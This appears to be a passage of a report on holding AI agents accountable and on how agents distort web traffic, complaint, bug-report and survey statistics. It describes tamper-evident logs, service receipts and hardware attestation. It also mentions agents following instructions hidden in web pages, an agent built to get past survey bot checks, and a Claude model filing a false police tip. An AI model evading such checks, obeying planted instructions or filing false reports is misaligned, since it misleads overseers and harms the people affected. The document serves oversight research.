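Simple arithmetic shows the principle, although real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256. Suppose an agent has overspent, and the first three entries in its log are for £40, £46 and £46. To calculate each entry's fingerprint, the software multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the number of pounds in the new entry, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. The first entry has no predecessor, so its fingerprint is 40. For the second, 3 × 40 + 46 is 166, which leaves a remainder of 65. For the third, 3 × 65 + 46 is 241,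 which leaves a remainder of 39.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | After the operator changes £40 to £50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:03 Buyer allows up to £40 | 40 | 50 |
| 10:04 Agent puts a £46 kettle in the basket | 65 | 95 |
| 10:05 Agent pays £46 | 39 | 28 |

If the operator later changes the buyer's limit to £50 to hide the mistake, the old fingerprints no longer fit. The operator can recompute all three, but the last one is then 28 instead of 39, so anyone who wrote down the 39 on the day can see that something has changed. The protection therefore depends on an outsider having a copy of a recent fingerprint, because an operator that keeps the whole chain to itself can rewrite it without being detected. A real hash function also stops the operator from finding a different entry that gives the old fingerprint, which would be easy with this arithmetic.

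Suppose the agent also ordered a £12 bottle of descaler, and the software never recorded it. The three fingerprints would still be 40, 65 and 39, and every check would succeed, because a chain can only expose changes to the entries it contains.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested his own system, which detected all three kinds of tampering he tried and recorded every call to a model or tool that the tests expected. But it captured only about 65% of the evidence that ten test scenarios called for, because it doesn't yet record some types of event. He adds that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

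### Receipts from the services

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, starts from the objection that an agent or its operator shouldn't be the only witness to its own conduct. Services are better placed to be witnesses, since they receive the agent's requests and usually don't work for the operator. In his system, called Sello, each service signs a receipt for what it saw. A purchase would work roughly as follows:

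1. The agent shows the shop a token that sets out what it may do. The token also contains a public encryption key that belongs to the user, and the token issuer's signature prevents anyone from substituting another key.
2. The shop accepts or refuses the order and writes a receipt. The receipt gives the type of action, the time and the outcome, along with hashes of what the agent sent and what the shop sent back.
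3. The shop encrypts the receipt with the user's key and signs it with its own.
4. The shop submits the receipt to a public log that only allows additions. Independent witnesses sign the state of the log, so its keeper can't secretly rewrite it.
5. The user searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

The operator can't forge a receipt, because it doesn't have the shop's signing key. Only the user can read a receipt's contents. Other people can see which service signed it and a code derived from the token, and anyone who has the token can count the receipts linked to it. A regulator needs the user's help to read them. Figuera suggests that services could also encrypt each receipt for a regulator, but he hasn't built this, and it would let the regulator read people's records without their knowledge.

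A shop that colludes with the operator can sign a receipt for something that never happened. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services. A genuine purchase might leave receipts with the shop, the payment company and the courier, so a receipt from the shop alone would look suspicious. This doesn't work if all the services collude, or if the action involved only one service.

A shop can also decline to issue receipts. Figuera wrote in May 2026 that no services had adopted them, and he saw no reason for services to do so on their own. He hopes that regulators will require receipts, that payment systems will pay only services that issue them, or that customers will prefer such services. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on his laptop, not counting the time to send it to a public log, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A company that makes cancellation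 difficult has a stronger reason to refuse, because receipts would give its customers evidence against it.

Receipts can go missing even when the services cooperate. The keeper of the public log might return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. To guard against this, users could copy the whole log and search it themselves, or services could send receipts to several logs.

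Sello also works only if the agent presents a token. Perplexity's Assistant, which reaches Amazon as part of the customer's browser, would get no receipt because its requests don't include one. Receipts therefore require some of the same cooperation as identification, although the token needn't identify the user to the shop.

### Forty actions and forty-three receipts

Suppose a small firm uses a remote agent to order office supplies. One day, the operator's log lists 40 actions on outside services, but the firm finds 43 receipts. The log may be missing three actions, but the firm has to match the records one by one to find out.

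The firm's software hashes the request in each log entry and looks for a receipt with the same hash and about the same time. If the operator had changed "two boxes of paper" to "one box of paper" in the log, the hashes would differ, leaving both the log entry and the receipt unmatched.

| Result | Number | What the firm finds |
|---|---|---|
| In both records | 38 | The requests match |
| Only in the log | 2 | One service doesn't issue receipts; the other does but has no trace of the request |
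| Only in the receipts | 5 | Two repeat requests after a slow connection, one request by a second agent using the same token, and two downloads of past orders that nobody can explain |

The records differ on seven actions. Four have innocent explanations, which leaves one action that only the operator reports and two downloads that only a supplier reports. Even if the log and the receipts had each totalled 40, they could still have differed in this way.

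The receipts for the two downloads show which supplier signed them, when, and for what type of action. They contain only hashes of the data, so the firm has to ask the supplier what the agent downloaded. The agent may have malfunctioned, or followed instructions hidden in a web page. The operator may have deleted two lines, someone may have stolen the token, or the supplier may have signed receipts for requests it never received. The comparison doesn't show which of these happened, but it gives the firm two specific events to investigate instead of a day's activity.

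### What secure hardware can prove

Receipts record an agent's conduct from the outside. An operator can also use attestation by secure hardware to offer evidence about what is running on its own computers. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. Before the program starts, the processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the program's code and settings.

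An outsider who wants to check the program sends the processor a random number. The processor signs the measurement together with that number, using a secret key that only the hardware holds. The outsider then checks that the manufacturer vouches for the key, that the measurement matches the hash of the program the operator claims to run, and that the signed number is the one they sent, so the operator can't be reusing an old answer.

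This could make an operator's log more trustworthy. If the measured program contains both the agent and the software that logs its actions, and the agent can reach the internet only through that software, the operator can't switch off the logging without changing the measurement. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes related research in which agents run in protected cloud machines that produce a token for each action, recording where the action came from.

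Attestation can also help when an operator's code is a trade secret. A measurement of secret code shows, on its own, only whether the program has changed. But the operator could let an independent auditor inspect the code in confidence and publish the measurement of the version it approved. Customers could then check that the operator is running that version without seeing the code, though they would have to trust the auditor and the processor's manufacturer.

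None of this shows that the agent behaved properly. The buyer's instructions and the web pages the agent reads arrive after the processor has taken the measurement. Programs with identical measurements can therefore buy different kettles, or obey a malicious instruction hidden in a product review. If the logging works, the log will show what the agent did, but someone still has to read it and judge whether the buyer would have agreed.

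An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. To be sure that an order came from the approved program, the shop would have to check an attestation linked to the connection that carried the order. Agents would then have to identify their software to every shop that asked.

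## How much of the traffic signal has been lost

Two counts from 2026 make the observability gap look very large or negligible. In June, bots made about 57% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network. In November, Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, reported that agents made up 0.2% of the 9.8 million visitors his detection service had seen in 30 days. Both can be right, because the first is bots' share of requests and the second is agents' share of visitors. Neither includes the people who used to visit a website and now get their answer from a chatbot.

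### What each figure counts

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced the 57% figure on 3 June. It covers every kind of bot, including crawlers for search and AI training. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Rynne Whitnah says that bots like these have outnumbered people for quite a long time. Her colleague Sandi Besen adds that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches, so requests can multiply while the number of people stays the same. Thales, a security software company, instead puts bots at 53% of all internet traffic, according to Chang (2026), while Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* puts them at 35% of visits to more than 5,000 websites.

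HUMAN Security's figure of about 2% for agents seems to be a share of AI-driven traffic rather than of all traffic. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), the company's chief executive describes it as a share of all the traffic the company observes. But HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) puts agents at 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. AI-related bots make about a tenth of visits to the sites that Known Agents measures, so if the 1.7% share applied there, agents would make about 0.17% of visits. This estimate is rough because it combines two companies' data from different periods, but it is close to Packer's 0.2%.

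Rijo (2026), citing Cloudflare data in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*, puts training crawlers at 50.6% of all traffic and search bots at 10.7%. Together that is 61.3%, more than the 57.4% he gives for all bots. The two figures are more likely shares of AI crawling, which is how Digital Applied (2026) presents similar percentages for May.

Microsoft Clarity, a free analytics tool, detected 5.2 million sessions involving agents on 230,511 sites over four weeks in August and September (Rijo, 2026, *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*). That is an average of 23 sessions per site, or less than one a day. The study gives no total for all sessions, so Packer estimated the agents' share using plausible totals. Agents would account for about 0.05% of sessions if the average site had 50,000 a month, and about 0.25% if it had 10,000.

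Microsoft Clarity's later study, *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026), supplies the missing traffic total for 979 shopping sites, drawn from those with the most agent traffic. On 28 November, the busiest day, these sites had 497,870 agent sessions and about 546.4 million human sessions, so agents accounted for 0.09% of the total.

TollBit, which works with publishers, counted one AI bot visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025 and one for every 31 at the end, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. The bots include training crawlers and fetchers. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) warns that agents that drive a real browser look human in a site's logs, so TollBit may well have counted them as people.

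Such different figures can describe the same traffic, as an invented day at the kettle shop shows. A thousand people open five pages each, which makes 5,000 requests. Crawlers and fetchers, all from AI companies, download 6,600 pages without running any scripts. Two agents open 60 pages each in a real browser, and the shop recognises both as agents. Automated requests make up 6,720 of the 11,720 total, or 57%. Agents make 120 of those 6,720, or 1.8%. The two agents are 0.2% of the 1,002 visitors that ran the pages' scripts.

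| Source | What it counts | Result | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | Requests for web pages | About 57% from bots | Tools to block bots or charge them |
| HUMAN Security, December 2025 | AI-driven traffic | 1.7% from agents | Detection and control of agents |
| Packer, November 2026 | Visitors that run scripts | 0.2% agents, 44% bots | Telltale Bot, a detection service |
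| Rijo on Microsoft Clarity, August to September 2026 | Sessions involving an agent | 5.2 million, no total | Advertising, and AI assistants for shops |
| Microsoft Clarity, 28 November 2026 | Sessions on 979 shopping sites | 0.09% involved an agent | As above |
| TechRadar on TollBit, late 2025 | Visits by AI bots and by people | 1 to 31 | A paywall for bots and agents |

All of these companies benefit if people believe that automated visitors matter. *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web* (Brady, 2026) reports that Prince wants AI companies to pay for the pages they take. Cloudflare would handle the charging. Packer's low figure goes against his own interest, which is a reason to take it seriously. But his sample is much weaker than Cloudflare's. His service is two months old and has a few dozen customers, who probably signed up because they suspected they had a bot problem.

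### Whether agents are about to become common

Agent traffic has grown quickly from almost nothing. The weekly total in Clarity's data nearly doubled in three weeks to almost 2 million sessions, according to Naghdy (2026), in *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse*, a post that also launched Microsoft's dashboard for tracking agents. Packer compares projections from such figures to plotting a newborn's growth and concluding that the child will be 17 feet tall at three. Prince expects a thousand automated requests for every human one by about 2031, but admits that all his predictions on the subject have been wrong so far. (They were too cautious.)

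Growth hasn't been steady either. Akamai (2026), which also sells protection against bots, saw agent traffic fall in nearly every industry after the November 2025 sales, while other AI traffic rose. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports a rise of 14.8% in June and a fall of 3.8% in July. During the 2026 sales, Meta paid users of its Muse agent $25 after their first $100 purchase. Muse averaged 53% more sessions a day that weekend than over the previous nine days, though some of the increase was probably ordinary holiday shopping.

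Agents are already common where there is no web page to visit. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that agents issue 70% of the commands used to reach data through the programming interface of Stripe, a payments company. Even if agents make up a small share of website visitors, a regulator can't conclude that they do little business through such interfaces.

### How detection errors distort a share

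Packer's 0.2% is the share of visitors that his software identified as agents. The true share also depends on how many agents it missed and how many other visitors it mistook for agents. Let *p* be the true share, *r* the fraction of agents the detector catches, and *f* the fraction of people it wrongly flags. The observed share, *s*, is then

*s* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

and solving for the true share gives

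*p* = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose the detector flags 0.2% of all sessions (*s*), catches 30% of agents (*r*) and wrongly flags 0.05% of people (*f*). The true share of agents is then (*s* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*) = 0.15/29.95, or about 0.5%, two and a half times the observed share. Out of a million sessions, about 5,000 would be agents, and the detector would catch 1,500 of them. It would also flag about 500 people. A quarter of the sessions the shop labels as agents would belong to people, and the shop would count about 3,500 agents as human customers.

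The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. In each row below, the observed share is 0.2%.

| Agents caught (*r*) | People misjudged (*f*) | True share (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.17% |
| 30% | 0.05% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 0.15% | 0.17% |

Nobody knows *r* and *f* for the detectors behind these studies, and Rijo notes that Clarity's study doesn't describe how it recognises an agent. The formula does limit *f*. If the detector flags agents at a higher rate than people, *f* can't exceed *s*, because otherwise the people it mistook for agents would push the observed share above 0.2%. That is a demanding standard. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot-detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. Those systems look for bots in general, so the rate doesn't apply directly to agent detectors, but it shows how often detection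 can be wrong.

Detectors also catch some types of agent more often than others. A detector might catch 95% of remote agents, which often sign their requests or come from known addresses, but only 5% of local ones. Of 1,000 agent sessions split evenly between the two, it would find 500. If users then switched to local agents until those made up 800 of the 1,000 sessions, it would find 230. Measured agent traffic would fall by more than half even though people were using agents just as much. This could partly explain declines like the one Akamai saw, although Akamai blames shops that don't give agents precise enough product information.

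Different detectors may be detecting largely different agents. In July, HUMAN Security attributed 47% of the agent traffic it saw to Perplexity's Comet browser and 24% to Claude's Chrome extension, both of which run on the user's device. Clarity's November figures list Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, but not Perplexity. The market changed between July and November, but a shop that switched from one tool to the other could still mistake a difference between detectors for a change in its visitors.

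A company can estimate *r* by sending agents to its own site and counting how many it detects, and *f* by testing sessions it knows were human. The November test of ten automated clients was a small effort of this kind. Calculating an overall rate from such results would also require knowing how often people use each agent, and the operators hold most of that information.

### How few agents it takes to mislead a shop

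Suppose agents make up 500 of a shop's 10,000 sessions. People buy in 2% of their sessions, and agents buy in 25% of theirs because users send them after deciding to buy. People place 190 orders and agents place 125, for a total of 315 and a purchase rate of 3.15%. The rate is more than half again as high as the 2% the shop had before, so its website seems to have improved, although people are buying as often as they used to.

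The numbers in that example are invented, and so far agents do the opposite. On the 979 shopping sites, Clarity detected a purchase in 10,251 of about 5.1 million agent sessions, or 0.2%. At that rate, the 500 agents would place one order and the shop's purchase rate would fall to 1.91%. If agents made up only 0.2% of sessions, as in Packer's data, the purchase rate would barely change.

Clarity's earlier study recorded a checkout event in 25.21% of agent sessions and 14.65% of human ones, but these figures don't show how many purchases were completed, because checkout events include people and agents who start to pay and then stop. The study also can't separate an agent's clicks from those of a user who takes over to enter a card number. According to Rijo, the percentages seem to be based on about 1.2 million sessions rather than all 5.2 million. HUMAN Security found that only 2.6% of agent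 activity in July was on checkout and payment pages, but that is a share of traffic rather than of sessions, and an agent may look at dozens of products before it reaches one checkout.

Agents distort page views much sooner than purchase rates. If agents make 200 of a shop's 100,000 monthly visits, they account for 0.2% of visits. But if each agent opens 60 pages and each person opens four, agents account for almost 3% of page views. In an article for VentureBeat, Shashwat Jain, an engineer at Amazon, describes a retail team that sees more product views and more items going into baskets. Some of this activity comes from agents comparing prices, though the team would normally take it for growing demand. Agents also won't spread their page views evenly over the shop, so a product with 50 interested customers a month could appear to have twice as many after one busy weekend of price comparisons.

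Meta's $25 offer also made the data easy to misread. Over the weekend of the offer, the number of Muse sessions with a detected purchase nearly doubled on the sites Clarity studied. A shop that had just changed its checkout might have attributed the increase to the new design.

### Visits that never happen

Agents still visit the site, but a reader who gets an answer from a chatbot or a search engine may not. Fewer visits don't prove that a site has lost readers to AI, because people also leave websites for social media or lose interest.

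Wikipedia is a good example because it publishes its page views and sells no advertising. In *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025), Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. He blamed both AI and social media, since search engines now answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's content, and younger people look for information on video platforms. He didn't estimate how much each contributed.

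The foundation saw this decline only after correcting its data. Around May 2025, Wikipedia's human traffic appeared to rise, with much of the increase coming from Brazil. The foundation then improved its detection system, applied it to earlier months and found that bots built to evade detection had caused much of the rise.

The evidence that AI was the cause is better for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions. Activity there was already falling before ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate AI's effect. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months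 of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's activity had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Some Russian and Chinese programmers could get around the restrictions, which would make the true effect larger.

In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) studied the browsing of 900 American adults. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. But Google doesn't show summaries at random. They may appear more often for questions that can be answered in a sentence, which would have sent publishers fewer clicks anyway.

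TollBit reported that human visits to its publishers' sites fell by 9.4% in the second quarter of 2025. Visits rose by 1% in the third quarter and fell by about 5% in the fourth, according to Digiday. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from the effects of the news cycle or the season. Other sites gained visits over much of the same year. PPC Land's *Microsoft Clarity reveals how AI assistants are reshaping website traffic patterns* reports that visits from search engines to sites using Clarity grew by 24% in eight months, while visits from AI assistants grew by 155% from a very small base. On the sites that Known Agents tracks, AI chats still send only 0.1% of human visits, far too few to make up for a serious loss of visits from search.

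Publishers sometimes measure their loss by comparing how many pages an AI company's crawler downloads with how many readers the company sends back. Digital Applied cites an estimate of 23,951 pages per reader for Anthropic's crawler in early 2026 and about 111 for Perplexity's. These ratios are useful in an argument about payment, but they don't measure how many readers a site lost, because a page downloaded once may help answer many questions or none.

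Software documentation is the clearest example of visits falling while use grows. In January 2026, Adam Wathan, who created Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling websites, said that traffic to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, although the tool was more popular than ever. His company's revenue had fallen by close to 80%, because developers learned about its paid products from the documentation. AI coding tools can write Tailwind code without the programmer opening the documentation, so they are a likely cause of the lost visits. They may not explain the whole fall in revenue, because free competitors to the paid products had also appeared.

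### What this does to research

Researchers use searches, page views and forum posts to estimate things that are harder to observe, such as how many people have flu or which programming tools are becoming popular. These methods were already fragile before AI. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) showed that Google's system for estimating flu from searches overestimated it in 100 of 108 weeks. One likely reason was that Google kept changing its search engine, which changed what people typed.

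Chatbots change behaviour more than those adjustments did. Google Trends, a public tool that many researchers use, reports how popular a search is relative to all searches. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 searches concern flu symptoms, and people then move 30% of those searches and 10% of all others to chatbots. Symptom searches fall to 700 out of 89,800, and their share drops from 1% to 0.78%. A researcher would see a 22% decline in interest, even though just as many people were ill. Agents that run 20 searches for one question could raise the share instead, and the researcher can't tell from the published series how large either effect is.

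Before the Wikimedia Foundation corrected Wikipedia's page-view data, anyone who downloaded it in June 2025 and relied on the "human" category would have mistaken bot traffic for growing human interest in the pages the bots were reading. The foundation could reclassify the views because it still had detailed records, but a researcher with only the published totals couldn't have done so.

The number of Stack Overflow posts about a programming language has become a poor measure of how many people use it, since users can now ask a chatbot instead. The 2024 study is somewhat reassuring about the posts that remain, because it found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users and no significant change in quality as measured by readers' votes. But the study covers only the first months of ChatGPT, when it was much worse at programming than current systems are.

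Studies that record volunteers' browsing avoid some of these problems, because they can capture visits to chatbots as well as to websites. But if a volunteer uses a local agent, the recording software may log the agent's clicks as the volunteer's own. A study of whether people compare prices could then overstate how much they do so themselves.

### Which signals can still be trusted

Raw page requests are no longer a usable count of readers, mostly because of crawlers. Visitor counts from scripts are better, but 44% of the visitors in Packer's data were bots, so for a shop that doesn't filter them, bots are a many times larger problem than agents. MediaPost's *Microsoft Exposes AI Bot Site Traffic* describes a Clarity feature that fills in missing bot visits from a site's server logs, though some sites may have to pay for the connection.

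Page views and posts on reference sites, programming forums and documentation are already poor measures of interest in a subject. They have fallen enough to change the conclusions drawn from them, even if AI's exact share of the decline is uncertain. TollBit (2025) expects that agents that look like human visitors will next hide the decline by making publishers' audiences appear to recover.

Purchase rates and time spent on a page are still mostly reliable at an ordinary shop, because few agents are detected. Even if their true share were 1.5%, most averages wouldn't change much. Orders and payments are even more reliable for counting sales, since an agent's order brings in money and uses up stock just as anyone else's does, although they reveal less about why the customer bought.

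A site-wide average can still hide a problem on one page. Suppose 2,000 customers open a company's cancellation page in a month and 40% give up. If agents that never give up handle 600 of those attempts, the recorded rate falls to 28%, although cancelling is no easier for a person. This can happen even if agents are rare on the rest of the site. Neither HUMAN Security's page categories nor Clarity's automatically detected events include cancellation, so a consumer authority can't tell from the published figures whether this is happening.

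## What happens to complaints, bug reports and surveys

If a consumer authority can't tell from traffic whether cancelling has become harder, it can still count complaints. People send complaints, bug reports and survey answers on purpose, so crawlers don't inflate their numbers as they do with page requests. But these reports depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to report it, and an AI agent can do both in the user's place.

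### From a fault to a complaint

Suppose a shop's website sometimes charges customers twice for delivery. Four things have to happen before a regulator hears about it, and an agent can change each of them.

1. **The fault occurs.** An agent may meet the fault instead of the user and get around it, for instance by starting the order again until the extra charge disappears.
2. **Someone notices.** A user who sees only "kettle ordered" may never check the bill. An agent that compares every charge with the order would notice more than most people do.
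3. **Someone decides to report it.** Complaining can cost a person an evening, but it costs an agent very little. An agent might file every time, or even when nothing has happened, as when a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026. It may also reword what the user wanted to say.
4. **The report reaches a body that can act on it.** A user may simply tell the agent that it got the order wrong, and the complaint then stays with the agent's operator. A chatbot can also send people to an ombudsman they had never heard of.

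The number of complaints equals the number of faults, times the share that people or agents notice, times the share of noticed faults that they report. In the invented example below, the website produces 10,000 faults in every case.

| Who deals with the faults | Faults left to notice | Noticed | Reported | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 50% | 4% | 200 |
| Agents quietly get around 80%, people deal with the rest | 2,000 | 50% | 4% | 40 |
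| Agents look for faults and file complaints | 10,000 | 90% | 60% | 5,400 |

A regulator who compared these counts would think the shop had either improved greatly or become 27 times worse. If half of the 200 people in the first row complained to an operator instead, the regulator would receive only 100 complaints.

Agents that file complaints distort the count long before they become common. If they handle 5% of the faults, they file 270 complaints and people file 190, so the total rises from 200 to 460. If the agents instead quietly work around most of those faults, the total falls only to 192. Silent workarounds therefore matter little until many people use agents, but they could then be harder to spot, because a falling count looks like an improvement. Customers without agents would still encounter the fault, but fewer other people would be complaining about it.

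### Why one regulator stopped trusting its complaints

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, forwards complaints to the companies involved and uses them to decide where to look for problems. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists about 352,000 complaints in 2019, 1.66 million in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 88% were about credit or other consumer reports, which lenders check before they lend.

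The report links the increase to language models and AI agents, which it says "empower bad actors to flood the system". It also says fraudulent complaints make it harder to monitor risk and decide which companies to investigate. In a later statement on its overhaul of the system, the CFPB said it could not rely on the data to reflect actual market conditions unless it fixed these problems. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026) covered the overhaul in June.

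The signal has clearly deteriorated, but AI is probably not the main reason. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The CFPB also blames credit repair firms, which charge people to have bad entries removed from their credit reports, and social media influencers who encourage followers to complain. The CFPB does not estimate how many complaints AI agents filed. One person can also complain about up to four companies in a single session, so fewer than 6.64 million people filed the 6.64 million complaints.

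McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun*, compared all 3.8 million complaint texts that the CFPB had published and found that 43% were word-for-word copies of another complaint. In 2025 the share reached 59.3%. Nearly a quarter of all the texts came from 204 letters and their close variants. Templates that appeared in several states already made up 36% of the longer texts in 2022, though ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of that November.

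McKenna writes a blog about fraud and used an AI model to prepare and write up the results. Only 22% of complaints have a published text. He says a shared template doesn't prove that a complaint is false, since people with a real error on their credit report may copy a letter too. Still, identical letters suggest copying rather than a chatbot writing each complaint from scratch.

AI could make the copying much harder to correct for. An analyst can group identical letters and count each group once, but software had given unique wording to 9,345 of the 9,617 copies of one letter in McKenna's data. If AI tools word every copy differently, the analyst may no longer be able to find the groups.

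### How much AI writes, and whether it helps

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), using a statistical method that estimates the AI-assisted share of a whole collection without judging each text. The estimated share rose from 1.5% before ChatGPT's release, which they treat as false positives, to 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. They warn that growth may have seemed to slow partly because AI text had become harder to recognise.

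*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examined 1,134,512 complaints and found a lower share written with AI, 9.8% in March 2024. It counted only complaints that a detection program gave an AI score of at least 99%, so it probably missed many that people had written with some AI help. Neither study covers 2025, when the number of complaints to the CFPB doubled again.

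Shin and colleagues also tested whether AI helps people get relief from companies, such as a refund or a corrected record. Companies granted relief in 49.3% of the complaints that were probably written by AI and 39.9% of those probably written by people. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used two predictors of AI use in each complainant's area: how many homes have internet access and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. Assuming that these predictors affect relief only through AI use, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

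Before ChatGPT, neither fact predicted relief, which supports the assumption. But something else may have changed in the same areas afterwards. McKenna found heavy use of templates in El Paso, Houston and South Florida, where many people speak Spanish at home, and template complaints won non-monetary relief more than twice as often as others. Some of the apparent effect of AI could come from credit repair firms.

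Experiments by Shin and colleagues avoid this problem. They had ChatGPT edit real complaints without changing the facts, then asked 1,010 participants across three experiments how likely they would be to offer compensation. On a seven-point scale, the edited versions scored about 0.3 higher in two experiments and 0.17 higher in the third, which used edited and original complaints of similar length. The participants weren't handling real claims, but the results suggest that good presentation helps.

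AI help with complaints makes relief rates a slightly less reliable measure of companies' conduct. If AI assists 18% of complaints and raises each one's chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, the average relief rate rises by about 1.2 points, even if companies treat people as before.

### Longer complaints and new complainants

In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to as many as 35% of the replies to its initial assessments. AI made some replies clearer, but others cited laws or past decisions that don't exist. Professional representatives sometimes sent about 200 pages in response to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to send "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints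 to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for more requests or more complicated ones. In 87% of them, AI mainly made sophisticated legal text easier to produce, and people generally handled the rest of the process themselves. The paper reports no clear evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, so most of the current trouble comes from chatbots rather than the agents in the third row of the table.

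The study acknowledges that its method would easily miss such agents. Officials can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter, but a short form looks much the same whether a person or an agent fills it in. The study also relies on other people's judgement that AI was responsible, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released.

A rise in complaints can also mean that more people are being heard. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, rose from 2,264 in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025 (European Ombudsman, 2026). The office believes this is partly because AI tools refer people looking for help to the Ombudsman. Its inquiries rose much less, from 415 to 492, so many of the extra complaints may have been outside its powers or too weak to pursue, though limited staff could also explain the difference.

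Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI use in areas with fewer graduates (19.9% of complaint text) than elsewhere (17.4%). Shin and colleagues found that AI spread first in areas where more people speak another language at home, and that its users would otherwise have been less likely to win relief. This suggests that AI helps people who struggle to make their case, but it doesn't show how many of them had never complained before, because the public data contain no lasting identifier for each person.

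If only 4% of people who notice a fault report it, the people who complained in the past were not a fair sample, because those with the time and confidence to write were more likely to do so. AI could make complaints more representative of the public, but this year's total could then not be usefully compared with last year's.

Agents could improve individual reports as well. A customer might write that the checkout "didn't work", whereas an agent could give the time, the page, the error message and the result of three further attempts. These details would help a regulator far more than a polished letter about consumer rights. But some faults matter because of their effect on a person. The Financial Ombudsman Service says it learns about that effect best from the consumer's "authentic voice", which a chatbot's rewording can hide.

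### Bug reports, which someone can test

Software projects depend on outsiders to report faults, and some pay a bounty for reports of security flaws. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many poor AI-generated reports. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* says that the project had received seven submissions within 16 hours and a total of 20 since the start of the year. These numbers are far smaller than the CFPB's, but a volunteer may need hours to check whether a single report describes a real flaw.

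The project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had already tried several remedies, according to LWN. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI, and people answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little, but not enough.

According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg has also seen people find real flaws with AI's help, and over 100 of their reports resulted in fixes. Bug reports are easier to check than most complaints, because a developer can run the program and see whether the flaw exists. As long as someone has time to test the reports, the number of confirmed flaws remains meaningful even when the number of reports doesn't.

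### Surveys may have the same problem

When complaints no longer reflect faults, an overseer can survey a sample of people about their experiences. But many surveys are now online, often with paid participants, and an agent can answer those too. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent to test whether the usual defences would catch it. These defences included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose software, and the agent got past them 99.8% of the time. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person.

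The experiment shows what an agent can do, but doesn't measure how many agents are answering surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply that Westwood and two later papers overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, which recruits paid survey participants, and another used to advise the company. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* describes a study, also with authors from Prolific, that found chatbots are not yet infiltrating survey data. An outside specialist called the study rigorous, but considers organised fraud by people a broader problem.

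Other evidence supports that concern. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the researcher Leib Litman found a global trade in survey accounts and showed that suspected bots were often people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

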